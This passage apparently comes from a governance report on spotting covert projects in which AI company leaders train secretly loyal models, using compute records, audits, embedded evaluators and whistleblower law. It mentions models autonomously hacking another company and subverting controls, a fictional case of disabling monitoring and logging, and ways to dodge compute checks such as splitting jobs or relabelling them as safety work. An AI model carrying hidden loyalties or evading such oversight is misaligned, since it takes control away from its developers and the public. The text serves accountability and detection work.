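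Another method is to count the tokens that chips can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model like the open Kimi K2.6. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts that stock at about 15 million H100-equivalents, which works out to about 33 to 1,300 tokens per second for each one.

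Epoch AI has also estimated that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is a little over eight tokens per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips could produce as many tokens as 40,000 to 1.6 million people thinking at once. The range is wide because the chips produce fewer tokens when each request includes more text. Agents on long tasks often make long requests, so the lower end is probably more relevant to them.

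A person and a model may need very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate therefore combined human thinking speed with data on how many tokens GPT-5 used for software tasks that take people a known time. It concluded that OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. At the same ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents could run a median of about 146,000, with an interval from 8,000 to 6 million.

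This is compatible with 6,000 to 7,500 copies because AI 2027's copies work faster than people. At 20 times human speed, 7,500 of them would do as much thinking as 150,000 people. The close match is partly luck, given how wide Epoch AI's interval is. The comparison shows why it is important to state whether a number refers to copies of a model or to the human work they could replace.

A covert project might need far fewer. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000. At AI 2027's rates, running one agent for each of those employees would take about 13,000 to 17,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of the imaginary company's stock. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic reported on its main internal platform would need 40,000 to 50,000, about 3 to 4 percent of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A hidden workforce could be as large as the frontier companies'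 combined staff and still be smaller than one company's ordinary internal use of agents.

Today's agents can't simply replace employees, however. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Kelly Hong tested six models, including the leading models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch AI's own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of virtual researchers might also be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and recombining the results. Ten thousand agents may therefore achieve much less than ten thousand good employees, especially on a concealed project, which can't get help from the rest of the company.

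How much compute the agents need also depends on what they do. Agents that write software or analyse documents mainly need chips to run on, while agents doing AI research also need chips for experiments. In AI 2027's forecast, experiments use a little over twice as much compute as the AI researchers in early 2027, and almost six times as much by the end of the year. At those ratios, a hidden research workforce that used 1 percent of a company's compute would need roughly another 2 to 6 percent for experiments, which would make it considerably easier to notice than a workforce of the same size that wrote software.

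The type of chip also matters, because H100-equivalents measure computing speed, while agents depend heavily on memory and the connections between chips as well. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its 8-bit computing power. According to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), computing power grew only 2.6 times over the same period, from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. In Epoch AI's model, one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips can run eight times as many agents as an H200, though its advantage in computing speed is much smaller. The GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output in a test with the model Kimi K3, so its real advantage may be smaller than eight times. Still, two projects with the same number of H100-equivalents could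 run very different numbers of agents.

In a September 2026 report for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimated that the cost of running AI at a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. If this continued, work that required 10,000 chips for 90 days, at a price of $43 million, would cost about $3.3 million a year later. A company that investigated only projects above 1 percent of its compute would have to keep lowering that threshold to catch an AI workforce of the same ability.

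## Telling a warning sign from ordinary business

An investigator who keeps lowering the threshold for what counts as unexplained compute will find more of it, and most of it will have an ordinary explanation. A mismatch between what leaders have said and how a company uses its chips is evidence of a covert project only if it appears more often at companies that have one than at companies that don't, and the evidence is stronger when that difference is larger.

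### How much one sign changes the probability

In an example with invented numbers, 1 percent of 10,000 companies have a covert project. A common mismatch, such as a team getting fewer chips than leaders promised, appears at 80 percent of the companies with a project and 40 percent of the others. A rarer sign appears at 30 percent of the companies with a project and 1 percent of the others.

| Sign | Companies with a covert project that show it | Other companies that show it | Probability of a covert project, given the sign |
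|---|---|---|---|
| Common mismatch | 80 of 100 | 3,960 of 9,900 | 2% |
| Rare sign | 30 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 23% |

Most covert projects cause the common mismatch, but so many innocent companies show it too that it only raises the probability of a covert project from 1 percent to about 2 percent. The rare sign misses 70 percent of covert projects but raises the probability to about 23 percent, which still means most companies that show it are innocent.

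The general formula is

probability after seeing the sign = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the probability before anyone sees the sign, a is how often the sign appears when there is a covert project, and b is how often it appears when there isn't. The strength of the evidence depends on a divided by b, which is 2 for the common mismatch and 30 for the rare sign. If a and b are equal, the sign tells us nothing.

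The 23 percent figure depends heavily on how often the rare sign appears at innocent companies. If it appeared at 3 percent of them instead of 1 percent, the figure would fall to about 9 percent. Those two rates would be very hard to tell apart because there are only a handful of leading AI companies to observe.

The starting probability is just as uncertain. If it were 0.1 percent, the rare sign would raise it to about 3 percent, and if it were 5 percent, to about 61 percent. Two people who agree about every sign could therefore still disagree about whether to worry. History gives little guidance on how often the executives of an AI company would hide a project from their own board. Davidson and colleagues count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but military officers and other elites carried these out by force or the threat of it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an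 interview with Filan, Davidson said mature democracies had been fairly robust to military coups, but less robust recently to heads of state who dismantle the checks on their power.

### Ordinary causes

Growing customer demand can change a lab's compute allocation within months. When research's share of OpenAI's compute fell in 2025, an employee who had heard that research came first might have found the change suspicious.

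Product launches can also override an announced priority. According to the Sun Journal, three people told reporters that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date. The summer before, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. The testers were short of time, but a launch could also reduce a team's chip budget.

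Sometimes a company has too few chips even for its main priorities. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman named OpenAI's top two applications as a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for its users. He said the company wouldn't have enough compute for even those two. Anyone at OpenAI who works on something else should expect a shortage, whether or not there is a covert project.

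OpenAI had also shut down video generation, so an old plan would show chips going to a product that no longer existed. Research plans change too, and OpenAI said in its superalignment announcement that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". In February 2026 it dismantled its mission alignment team, which was supposed to help ensure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). After a reorganisation like this, the old team's chips go to someone else, and a colleague with last quarter's plan may not know who has them.

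Safety pauses are a newer cause. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 over safety concerns. Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Suppose a company planned to use 40 percent of its compute for training but stops training for two weeks of a 13-week quarter. If managers give the chips to other teams, about 6 percent of the quarter's compute goes to unplanned work, which is about six times what the hidden workforce of several thousand agents described earlier would need. A pause could also make a covert project easier to notice, since jobs running on supposedly idle chips would need an explanation.

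Finally, companies keep secrets from their competitors. According to IBTimes UK's *AI 'God' Panic Erupts as OpenAI Insider Claims Tech Elites Are Racing*, Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI from the inside, describes a culture increasingly shaped by urgency, secrecy and competition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in April 2026 that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models became more powerful, and that one developer considered a new model too powerful to release. Restricted access to a powerful model is therefore weak evidence of a covert project.

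### Which mismatches are more informative

There is no confirmed covert project against which to test a ranking of mismatches. We can only reason about which ones an innocent company would rarely show. From weakest to strongest, a plausible order is:

1. a safety team that is short of chips
2. a large allocation with no named owner
3. records withdrawn from staff who used to see them
4. a project closed to the people who normally approve compute.

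A safety team can run short of chips for any of the ordinary reasons above, and a covert project may be far too small to cause a shortage. Leaders who were training a secret loyalty into a model would have a motive to weaken the researchers most likely to detect it. But researchers without chips tend to complain, as the superalignment team did, and the leaders might prefer to keep them busy and content. So it isn't clear that such shortages are more common at companies with a covert project.

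A large allocation with no named owner is stranger, because someone normally has to argue for a team's chips. It could still be spare machines, an outdated label or a product the company is hiding from rivals. It means little if an ordinary researcher can't identify the owner, but finance and infrastructure staff usually can, and they can ask if they don't know. If someone outside the leader's circle can name the owner and explain the work, there is little reason for suspicion. A refusal to tell even the finance department would be more worrying than the missing name.

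When a company withdraws records, employees can compare what they see now with what they saw before. The most common reasons are probably privacy and security, so the scope of the change matters. A new policy that hides everyone's jobs from everyone else is weak evidence of a concealed project. Hiding one project's jobs is more unusual, and turning off that project's logging is even more so, since the company could protect privacy by restricting access to the log instead. Davidson and colleagues argue that safeguards are harder to remove if they impose little burden and have a convincing justification. By the same reasoning, it is harder to find an innocent explanation for removing a log that is useful and easy to keep.

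Withholding records from outsiders is different from withholding them from a company's own staff. In September 2026 the Office of Representative Casar (2026) published a letter telling Altman that OpenAI had failed to release logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Casar had asked for them in August. The refusal may be a problem for Congress, but companies rarely hand over internal logs on request, and the refusal doesn't mean that OpenAI's staff lost access to them.

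A project closed to the people who normally approve compute comes last because competition explains it least well. Fear of leaks is a good reason to keep a project from most employees, but seldom from the few executives who decide how many chips it gets. Davidson and colleagues accept that national security, the risk of misuse and intellectual property can justify keeping information from the public, but they still want companies to share it with a significant number of employees, government officials, legislators and expert bodies. Bypassing the usual approvers can be innocent if the work requires a security clearance they lack, or if one of them is under investigation. At OpenAI, managers also have flexible pools of compute that they can assign on their own, so a small project may never need approval.

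Leaders could also invent an innocent reason. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a chief executive wants a copy of the company's AI to create secretly loyal systems. The copy needs access to certain databases and computing clusters, and someone has to switch off some of the monitoring and logging for a while. The chief executive has already collected many administrative permissions, and he gets the rest by telling a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams that he is secretly investigating insider threats. The story is believable because the company has recently discovered Chinese spies.

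Those employees might be unable to tell a real spy hunt from a cover story. Real spy hunts would also make restricted access and missing logs more common at innocent companies, so both would be weaker evidence of a concealed project just when a dishonest leader might want to use them. The employees could learn more by checking whether anyone independent of the chief executive, such as a director or an outside lawyer, knows about the investigation.

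### What the OpenAI shortfall indicates

The superalignment team's shortage is the best-documented mismatch, but it belongs to the weakest category. It can be read as showing that leaders' promises about compute do not bind them. OpenAI published a specific number, yet its executives could refuse the team's requests for months without having to explain why to anyone outside the company. Kahn wrote that the shortfall raised the question of whether to trust OpenAI's other public commitments.

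Some later evidence fits this reading. After OpenAI's models autonomously hacked another company in July 2026, AI safety experts were concerned that OpenAI may have crossed one of its own internal red lines (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). But the experts did not say it definitely had, and a rule about dangerous models is a different kind of commitment from a share of compute.

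The shortfall may instead be evidence only of commercial pressure. OpenAI's leaders may have meant the promise in July 2023 and then found that they needed the chips for products. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" supports this, as does the rush to test GPT-4o the spring he resigned. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, also wrote to Altman that OpenAI appeared to be "prioritizing commercial success over transparency and safety". Their letter quotes former directors who had accused Altman of withholding information, so they were not treating commercial pressure as an excuse.

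Both readings can be true. Commercial pressure may have led OpenAI's leaders to want the chips for something else, and they could take them because no binding obligation prevented it. The evidence for the second point is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The team didn't get the chips, and nobody with the power to enforce the promise did so.

If commercial pressure were the whole explanation, safety researchers should have received more compute as chips became less scarce. Outsiders can't check whether they did without a record of OpenAI's safety compute over time. Brockman's remark about the top two priorities also suggests that more chips may not ease the shortage much, because the company finds new uses for them.

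Neither reading makes a covert project at OpenAI much more likely. The case makes similar mismatches less informative, since it suggests that companies break such promises for ordinary reasons. If the common mismatch appeared at 70 percent of innocent companies instead of 40 percent, finding it would raise the probability of a covert project only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent.

The first reading could still matter for the future. Davidson and colleagues think many people would try to seize power only if they happened to have an easy opportunity. Leaders who can redirect compute without consequences have more of an opportunity, even if nobody has taken advantage of it yet. The shortfall is therefore a reason to want better controls on compute, whether or not it is a reason to suspect anyone.

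### Small projects, vague priorities and relabelling

There are serious objections to using mismatches at all. A project that adds a secret loyalty to an existing model may need only a few dozen chips, which no team would miss. Suppose half of all covert projects were that small, so the companies running them showed the common mismatch no more often than innocent companies do. The mismatch would then appear at 60 percent of companies with a covert project instead of 80 percent. Finding one would raise the probability of a covert project to only 1.5 percent, and not finding one would also be less reassuring.

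Leaders can also avoid a mismatch by stating their priorities vaguely. Altman's remark that safety must set the pace is compatible with giving safety research either 2 or 20 percent of the company's compute. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart their systems become, with safeguards before each step up. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists three steps that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September: outside evaluators inside AI companies, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and cooperation with authoritarian governments. None of the three steps sets a share of compute for any purpose.

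Leaders who can't predict next quarter's demand have good reason not to promise a percentage of compute, so a vague commitment isn't necessarily evasive. The vagueness is also mostly a problem for outsiders, because teams inside the company need actual budgets, and an employee can compare those with the chips the teams receive.

Publishing a precise target creates a different problem, because a company can meet it by relabelling existing work. A company that has promised 10 percent of its compute to safety but devotes only 6 percent could reach the target without reallocating any compute, by counting the 4 percent it already uses to check customers' requests for misuse.

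OpenAI's target broadened in this way, from superintelligence alignment to safety work across the whole company. OpenAI told the senators it had always intended the broader target, which may be true, but that target is much easier to meet.

A leader could also hide a covert project by labelling it as safety research. Safety researchers have legitimate reasons to train misaligned models on purpose, as OpenAI planned to do and as Lamerton and Roger did, so a safety budget may contain jobs that look almost exactly like an attempt to create a secretly loyal model. The false label would even help the company reach its published target. To tell the difference, a reviewer would have to find out what happened to the model afterwards. A test model should stay in the lab, but a secretly loyal one is useful to its creator only if people or other AI systems rely on it.

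### Compute as supporting evidence

These objections apply most strongly to using compute as an alarm by itself. Compute records can be much more useful for checking a suspicion that began elsewhere. Intelligence agencies use a similar method, and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies it to AI systems that escape human control. The paper distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would signal a threat in theory, from indications, which are documented instances of those behaviours. Its warning levels run from 0 to 5, and the description of level 4 includes three or more indicators converging in a single case.

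Their subject is the behaviour of AI systems, not of executives, but here too several signs together are stronger evidence than one. In the earlier example, a company that showed both the common mismatch and the rare sign would have a 38 percent probability of running a covert project, compared with 23 percent for the rare sign alone. This assumes that the two signs are independent. If a company closes a project to most staff and hides its records in the same week, both may follow from one decision to protect a new product, in which case the second sign adds very little.

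Compute records can help with even very small projects if the investigator knows what to look for. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies take a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training and store it in several safe places. If a later fingerprint doesn't match, someone has altered the model, and an investigator could search the job records for the period between the two fingerprints. A training job on four chips would never stand out in a company's quarterly totals, but it might in a list of the jobs that had access to that model.

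An employee's report can narrow the search in the same way. Suppose an employee says that a particular account secretly trained a model in a particular week, and investigators give this claim a 20 percent chance of being true. If it is true, they have a 90 percent chance of finding a matching job in the log. If it is false, they still have a 5 percent chance of finding an unrelated job that matches. Finding a matching job would raise the claim's probability from 20 to 82 percent, and finding none would lower it to about 3 percent.

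That only works if the log is reliable. If leaders could delete entries, so that a true report had only a 50 percent chance of matching one, finding no match would lower the probability only to about 12 percent.

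## Who could verify an allocation, and where an employee can take a discrepancy

To verify how a company uses its compute, an investigator needs records that the suspected leaders can't control or edit, and a way to find out what the jobs in those records were for. Most available checks provide only one of these. An employee who finds a discrepancy on their own has legal protection only in some circumstances.

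### Checks a company could set up

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing information about compute use with employees, which a company could do through a ledger that lists each project's chip-hours, owner and purpose. A company with 500,000 chips has about 1.09 billion chip-hours in a 13-week quarter, and the ledger's entries plus idle time must add up to that total. Leaders hiding a project on 5,000 chips would have to leave 1 percent of the total unexplained, record the chips as idle, or describe the project falsely. In Dean and Larsen's invented company, 7 percent of compute was idle, and few people would question a rise to 8 percent.

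A false project description would be the hardest to catch, because whoever maintains the ledger would probably record what the project's owner told them. A ledger that thousands of people can read could also leak to competitors, so a company might show most staff only broad categories and let a smaller group see individual projects. This would help catch a concealed project only if some of that group are independent of the chief executive.

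Leaders might also alter old entries. The digital fingerprints that Davidson and colleagues suggest for models would work on logs too. Each day, software could compute a fingerprint, a short code based on the log's contents, and send copies to the finance department, a director and an outside law firm. If anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprint. This wouldn't help if the entry was false from the start or if leaders had switched off the logging.

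Requiring several people to approve large jobs could stop a project before it began. A lab could, for example, require two executives to approve any job above 168,000 chip-hours, equal to 1,000 chips for a week. Further training on the scale of GPT-4, estimated earlier at 8,700 chips for 90 days, takes about 18.8 million chip-hours. A leader could split it into 112 jobs just below the limit, since a training run can stop and resume from a saved copy of the model. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to a project's total use. Even then, it would miss a secret loyalty that took 43 chips 90 days to train, or about 93,000 chip-hours.

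For small projects, it makes more sense to base approval requirements on which models a job can alter. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring permission from several people before anyone uses a model without its guardrails. They also want different human teams to control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work. They acknowledge that two people could conspire to approve a secret loyalty, and that many such measures would reduce productivity. A chief executive who appoints the approvers might avoid the need for a conspiracy by choosing people who don't ask questions.

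In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a director, unlike an ordinary employee, may inspect a company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the role. A director could ask for the underlying compute records as well as an executive's summary, but would need independent technical help to interpret them.

Stix and colleagues would give some of this work to an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would use technical monitoring and human review to enforce the company's rules on internal AI use. They also want companies to write a safety document for each advanced system before using it internally, and to share critical information with cleared staff and government agencies. They list capabilities, evaluations and safety measures as examples of that information, but not compute.

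### Records that outsiders hold

A lab's leaders can't edit a cloud provider's records, so those records can help check a ledger's total. If the ledger accounts for 400,000 rented chips but the providers billed the lab for 420,000, the ledger is missing 20,000. The providers wouldn't know what those chips were doing. Their contracts probably limit what they can tell anyone except the lab, and they have little commercial reason to investigate a large customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in labs that rent their chips.

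Financial auditors may be the closest thing to an existing independent check on compute allocation, because they can look inside the company. When a lab uses the same chips for research and customers, auditors have reason to test how its accountants divide the cost, since the method affects how profitable the product looks.

A financial audit is much less useful for checking how a lab divides compute within research. Moving chips from a safety team to another research project leaves total research spending unchanged, so the accounts can be correct even if a leader's statement about safety is false. Auditors also focus on amounts large enough to matter to investors. The hidden workforce of several thousand agents described earlier would cost about $43 million a quarter, less than half a percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

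### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have started, on very different terms.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

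Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the commercial sensitivity of compute information as an example of why the company shows evaluators things it won't publish. METR therefore appears able to get compute data from Anthropic, but it won't necessarily check how the company divides its chips.

METR had already done a similar investigation there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute. A German version of METR's summary, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, specifies that they saw training compute by area. With this evidence METR could rule out an obvious explanation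 for Anthropic's faster progress. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but found that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator could check a statement about compute the same way, by comparing it with private records and publishing any difference.

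The public might still be unable to check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster. He also said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised. An evaluator checking a compute claim might be able to say only that it was false, without giving the true share.

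OpenAI announced its pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive: saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff. The list doesn't mention compute budgets or job records. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Under the published terms, the evaluators' remit wouldn't include checking whether OpenAI kept a promise about safety compute.

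Apollo's assessment comes closest to looking for a secret loyalty. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls and whether training encourages them to. The researchers can examine code and training data, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) explains that OpenAI must agree to the models, periods and questions they cover. A model that leaders had hidden wouldn't be covered. If leaders had altered a model that was covered, the training data might reveal this. Davidson and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

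An employee with a suspicion would find it hard to approach these evaluators in confidence. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts them and whom OpenAI has not pre-approved, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. They also have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said publicly that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. The researchers may have had a grievance, but the restrictions they objected to are in the published terms.

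The evaluators' independence is also a problem. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on the companies for access. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

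### What the law makes companies disclose

No law discussed here appears to require an AI company to disclose how it divides its compute by purpose. Some require related information.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal use of models and explain how the company protects unreleased models from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. None of these duties requires a company to reveal any team's share of the chips.

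New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. If those auditors check a company against its own safety framework, they will have a reason to examine compute only where the framework includes a commitment about it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a compute disclosure rule. Providers of general-purpose models must document "the computational resources used to train the model", along with the training time, and give this to regulators on request. That figure covers one model at a time, so it doesn't show what else the company did with its chips. The act also largely exempts research and development on models before they reach the market, so a secret model that leaders used only inside the company could be outside its scope.

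The United States briefly had a broader requirement. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report the training of very large models and the location and total computing power of large clusters, but not how they divided that computing power among different purposes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Accounting rules require public companies to report their total spending on research and development. For each business segment, they must also report the significant expenses that their top decision-maker regularly sees. If a chief executive regularly saw compute costs split between training and serving customers, the company might have to report some of that split. The accounts would still be unlikely to distinguish one research project from another.

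### What protects an employee who reports a gap

Because companies don't have to disclose how they divide their compute, a discrepancy doesn't in itself violate these laws. Most whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct or danger to the public. The table gives the main terms of the laws an employee might rely on.

| Law | Who it protects | What the report must concern | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
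| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A violation of law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A violation of law, or a specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
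| Illinois's Whistleblower Act | Employees | A violation of law, or a specific danger to public health or safety | A government agency, or certain people inside the company |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, and contractors | A breach of EU law that it covers, including the AI Act | The company or a regulator, and the public in limited cases |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of public companies and some of their contractors | Fraud, or a violation of securities rules | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor |
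| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission | A possible violation of securities law | The Commission |

If an infrastructure engineer in San Francisco discovered that 20,000 chips listed as idle had been training a model for two months, the engineer probably wouldn't count as a covered employee under SB 53. The law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and this engineer's work is keeping the machines running, although such engineers see more of the computing jobs than anyone else. A safety researcher probably would qualify, but may be unable to see the records.

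Even a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to create certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Finding that supposedly idle chips are in use falls far short of this standard. Evidence of a secret loyalty might meet it, because a model that secretly serves one executive could arguably be evading the company's control, but no court is known to have decided the point.

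A violation of SB 53 itself would be easier to argue. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the company published a claim that a fifth of its compute went to preventing catastrophic risks while its leaders knew the real share was 2 percent, the gap could be evidence of a violation. Records showing that someone altered an unreleased model in breach of the company's framework could also be evidence. A discrepancy between the chip records and a remark at a staff meeting would be much weaker grounds.

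The same arguments could help the engineer under California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees regardless of their role. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section like California's, so employees there would depend mainly on the state's general law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. A report accusing the chief executive of running a concealed project could therefore be kept from him, though it would still go to colleagues who may be loyal to him. SB 53 doesn't list journalists or embedded evaluators as recipients, so an employee who went to them first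 might lose the act's protection.

An employee can take a discrepancy to the Attorney General, who is independent of the company and has already sued OpenAI over incidents involving its models, according to ITPro. A prosecutor can seek records that an employee can't obtain. Davidson and colleagues observe that keeping logs exposes a company to legal risk, because a court may order it to hand them over. A company might therefore keep fewer records for reasons unrelated to a covert project.

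These state protections may also change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden a considerable amount of state AI law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers reports of AI Act violations, but an engineer in San Francisco would struggle to enforce it against an American employer.

### False statements to investors

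Securities law is another route, particularly for companies that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic planned to do in November 2026. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission prohibits "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling securities, whether or not the statement concerns catastrophic risk. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

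The Supreme Court decided in 2024 that a company doesn't violate this rule by pure omission, such as saying nothing about how it divides its compute, although a half-truth can be a violation. Vague statements are also hard to challenge because courts often treat a claim such as "safety is our highest priority" as too general for investors to rely on. By contrast, "6 percent of our research compute goes to safety" is a factual claim that records can disprove.

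It is less certain that the error would be material. If a company with Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 claimed 6 percent but its records showed 3, the difference would be about $178 million, or 2 percent of its compute and infrastructure costs. Its total costs would be unchanged, because the money went to other research. Investors might still care if the company had used its safety work to win customers or reassure regulators. The Commission's staff have also warned companies not to assume that an error below 5 percent is immaterial. Such an error may be material if, for instance, it conceals an unlawful transaction.

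Where a company makes the statement affects what an investor has to prove. Under Rule 10b-5, the investor must show that the company acted knowingly or, in most courts, recklessly. If the false statement was in the registration document for a public share sale, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

A covert project might break another rule even if the company never said anything about compute. Public companies must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material personal interest, and the secret loyalty project estimated earlier would use about $190,000 of compute. If a chief executive used the company's chips to train a model to serve him personally, an employee could argue that this was such a transaction. The argument is untested, but because it depends on who benefits, it could apply to a project far too small to affect the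 company's profits.

The engineer would be safest reporting such suspicions to the Commission in writing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect a report to a supervisor at a public company, but the Dodd-Frank Act's stronger remedies apply only to people who have gone to the Commission. They can also receive 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. Employees of private companies can use this route too, since Rule 10b-5 covers private share sales. The Commission's rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting it, and this would cover exit agreements like those OpenAI once required.
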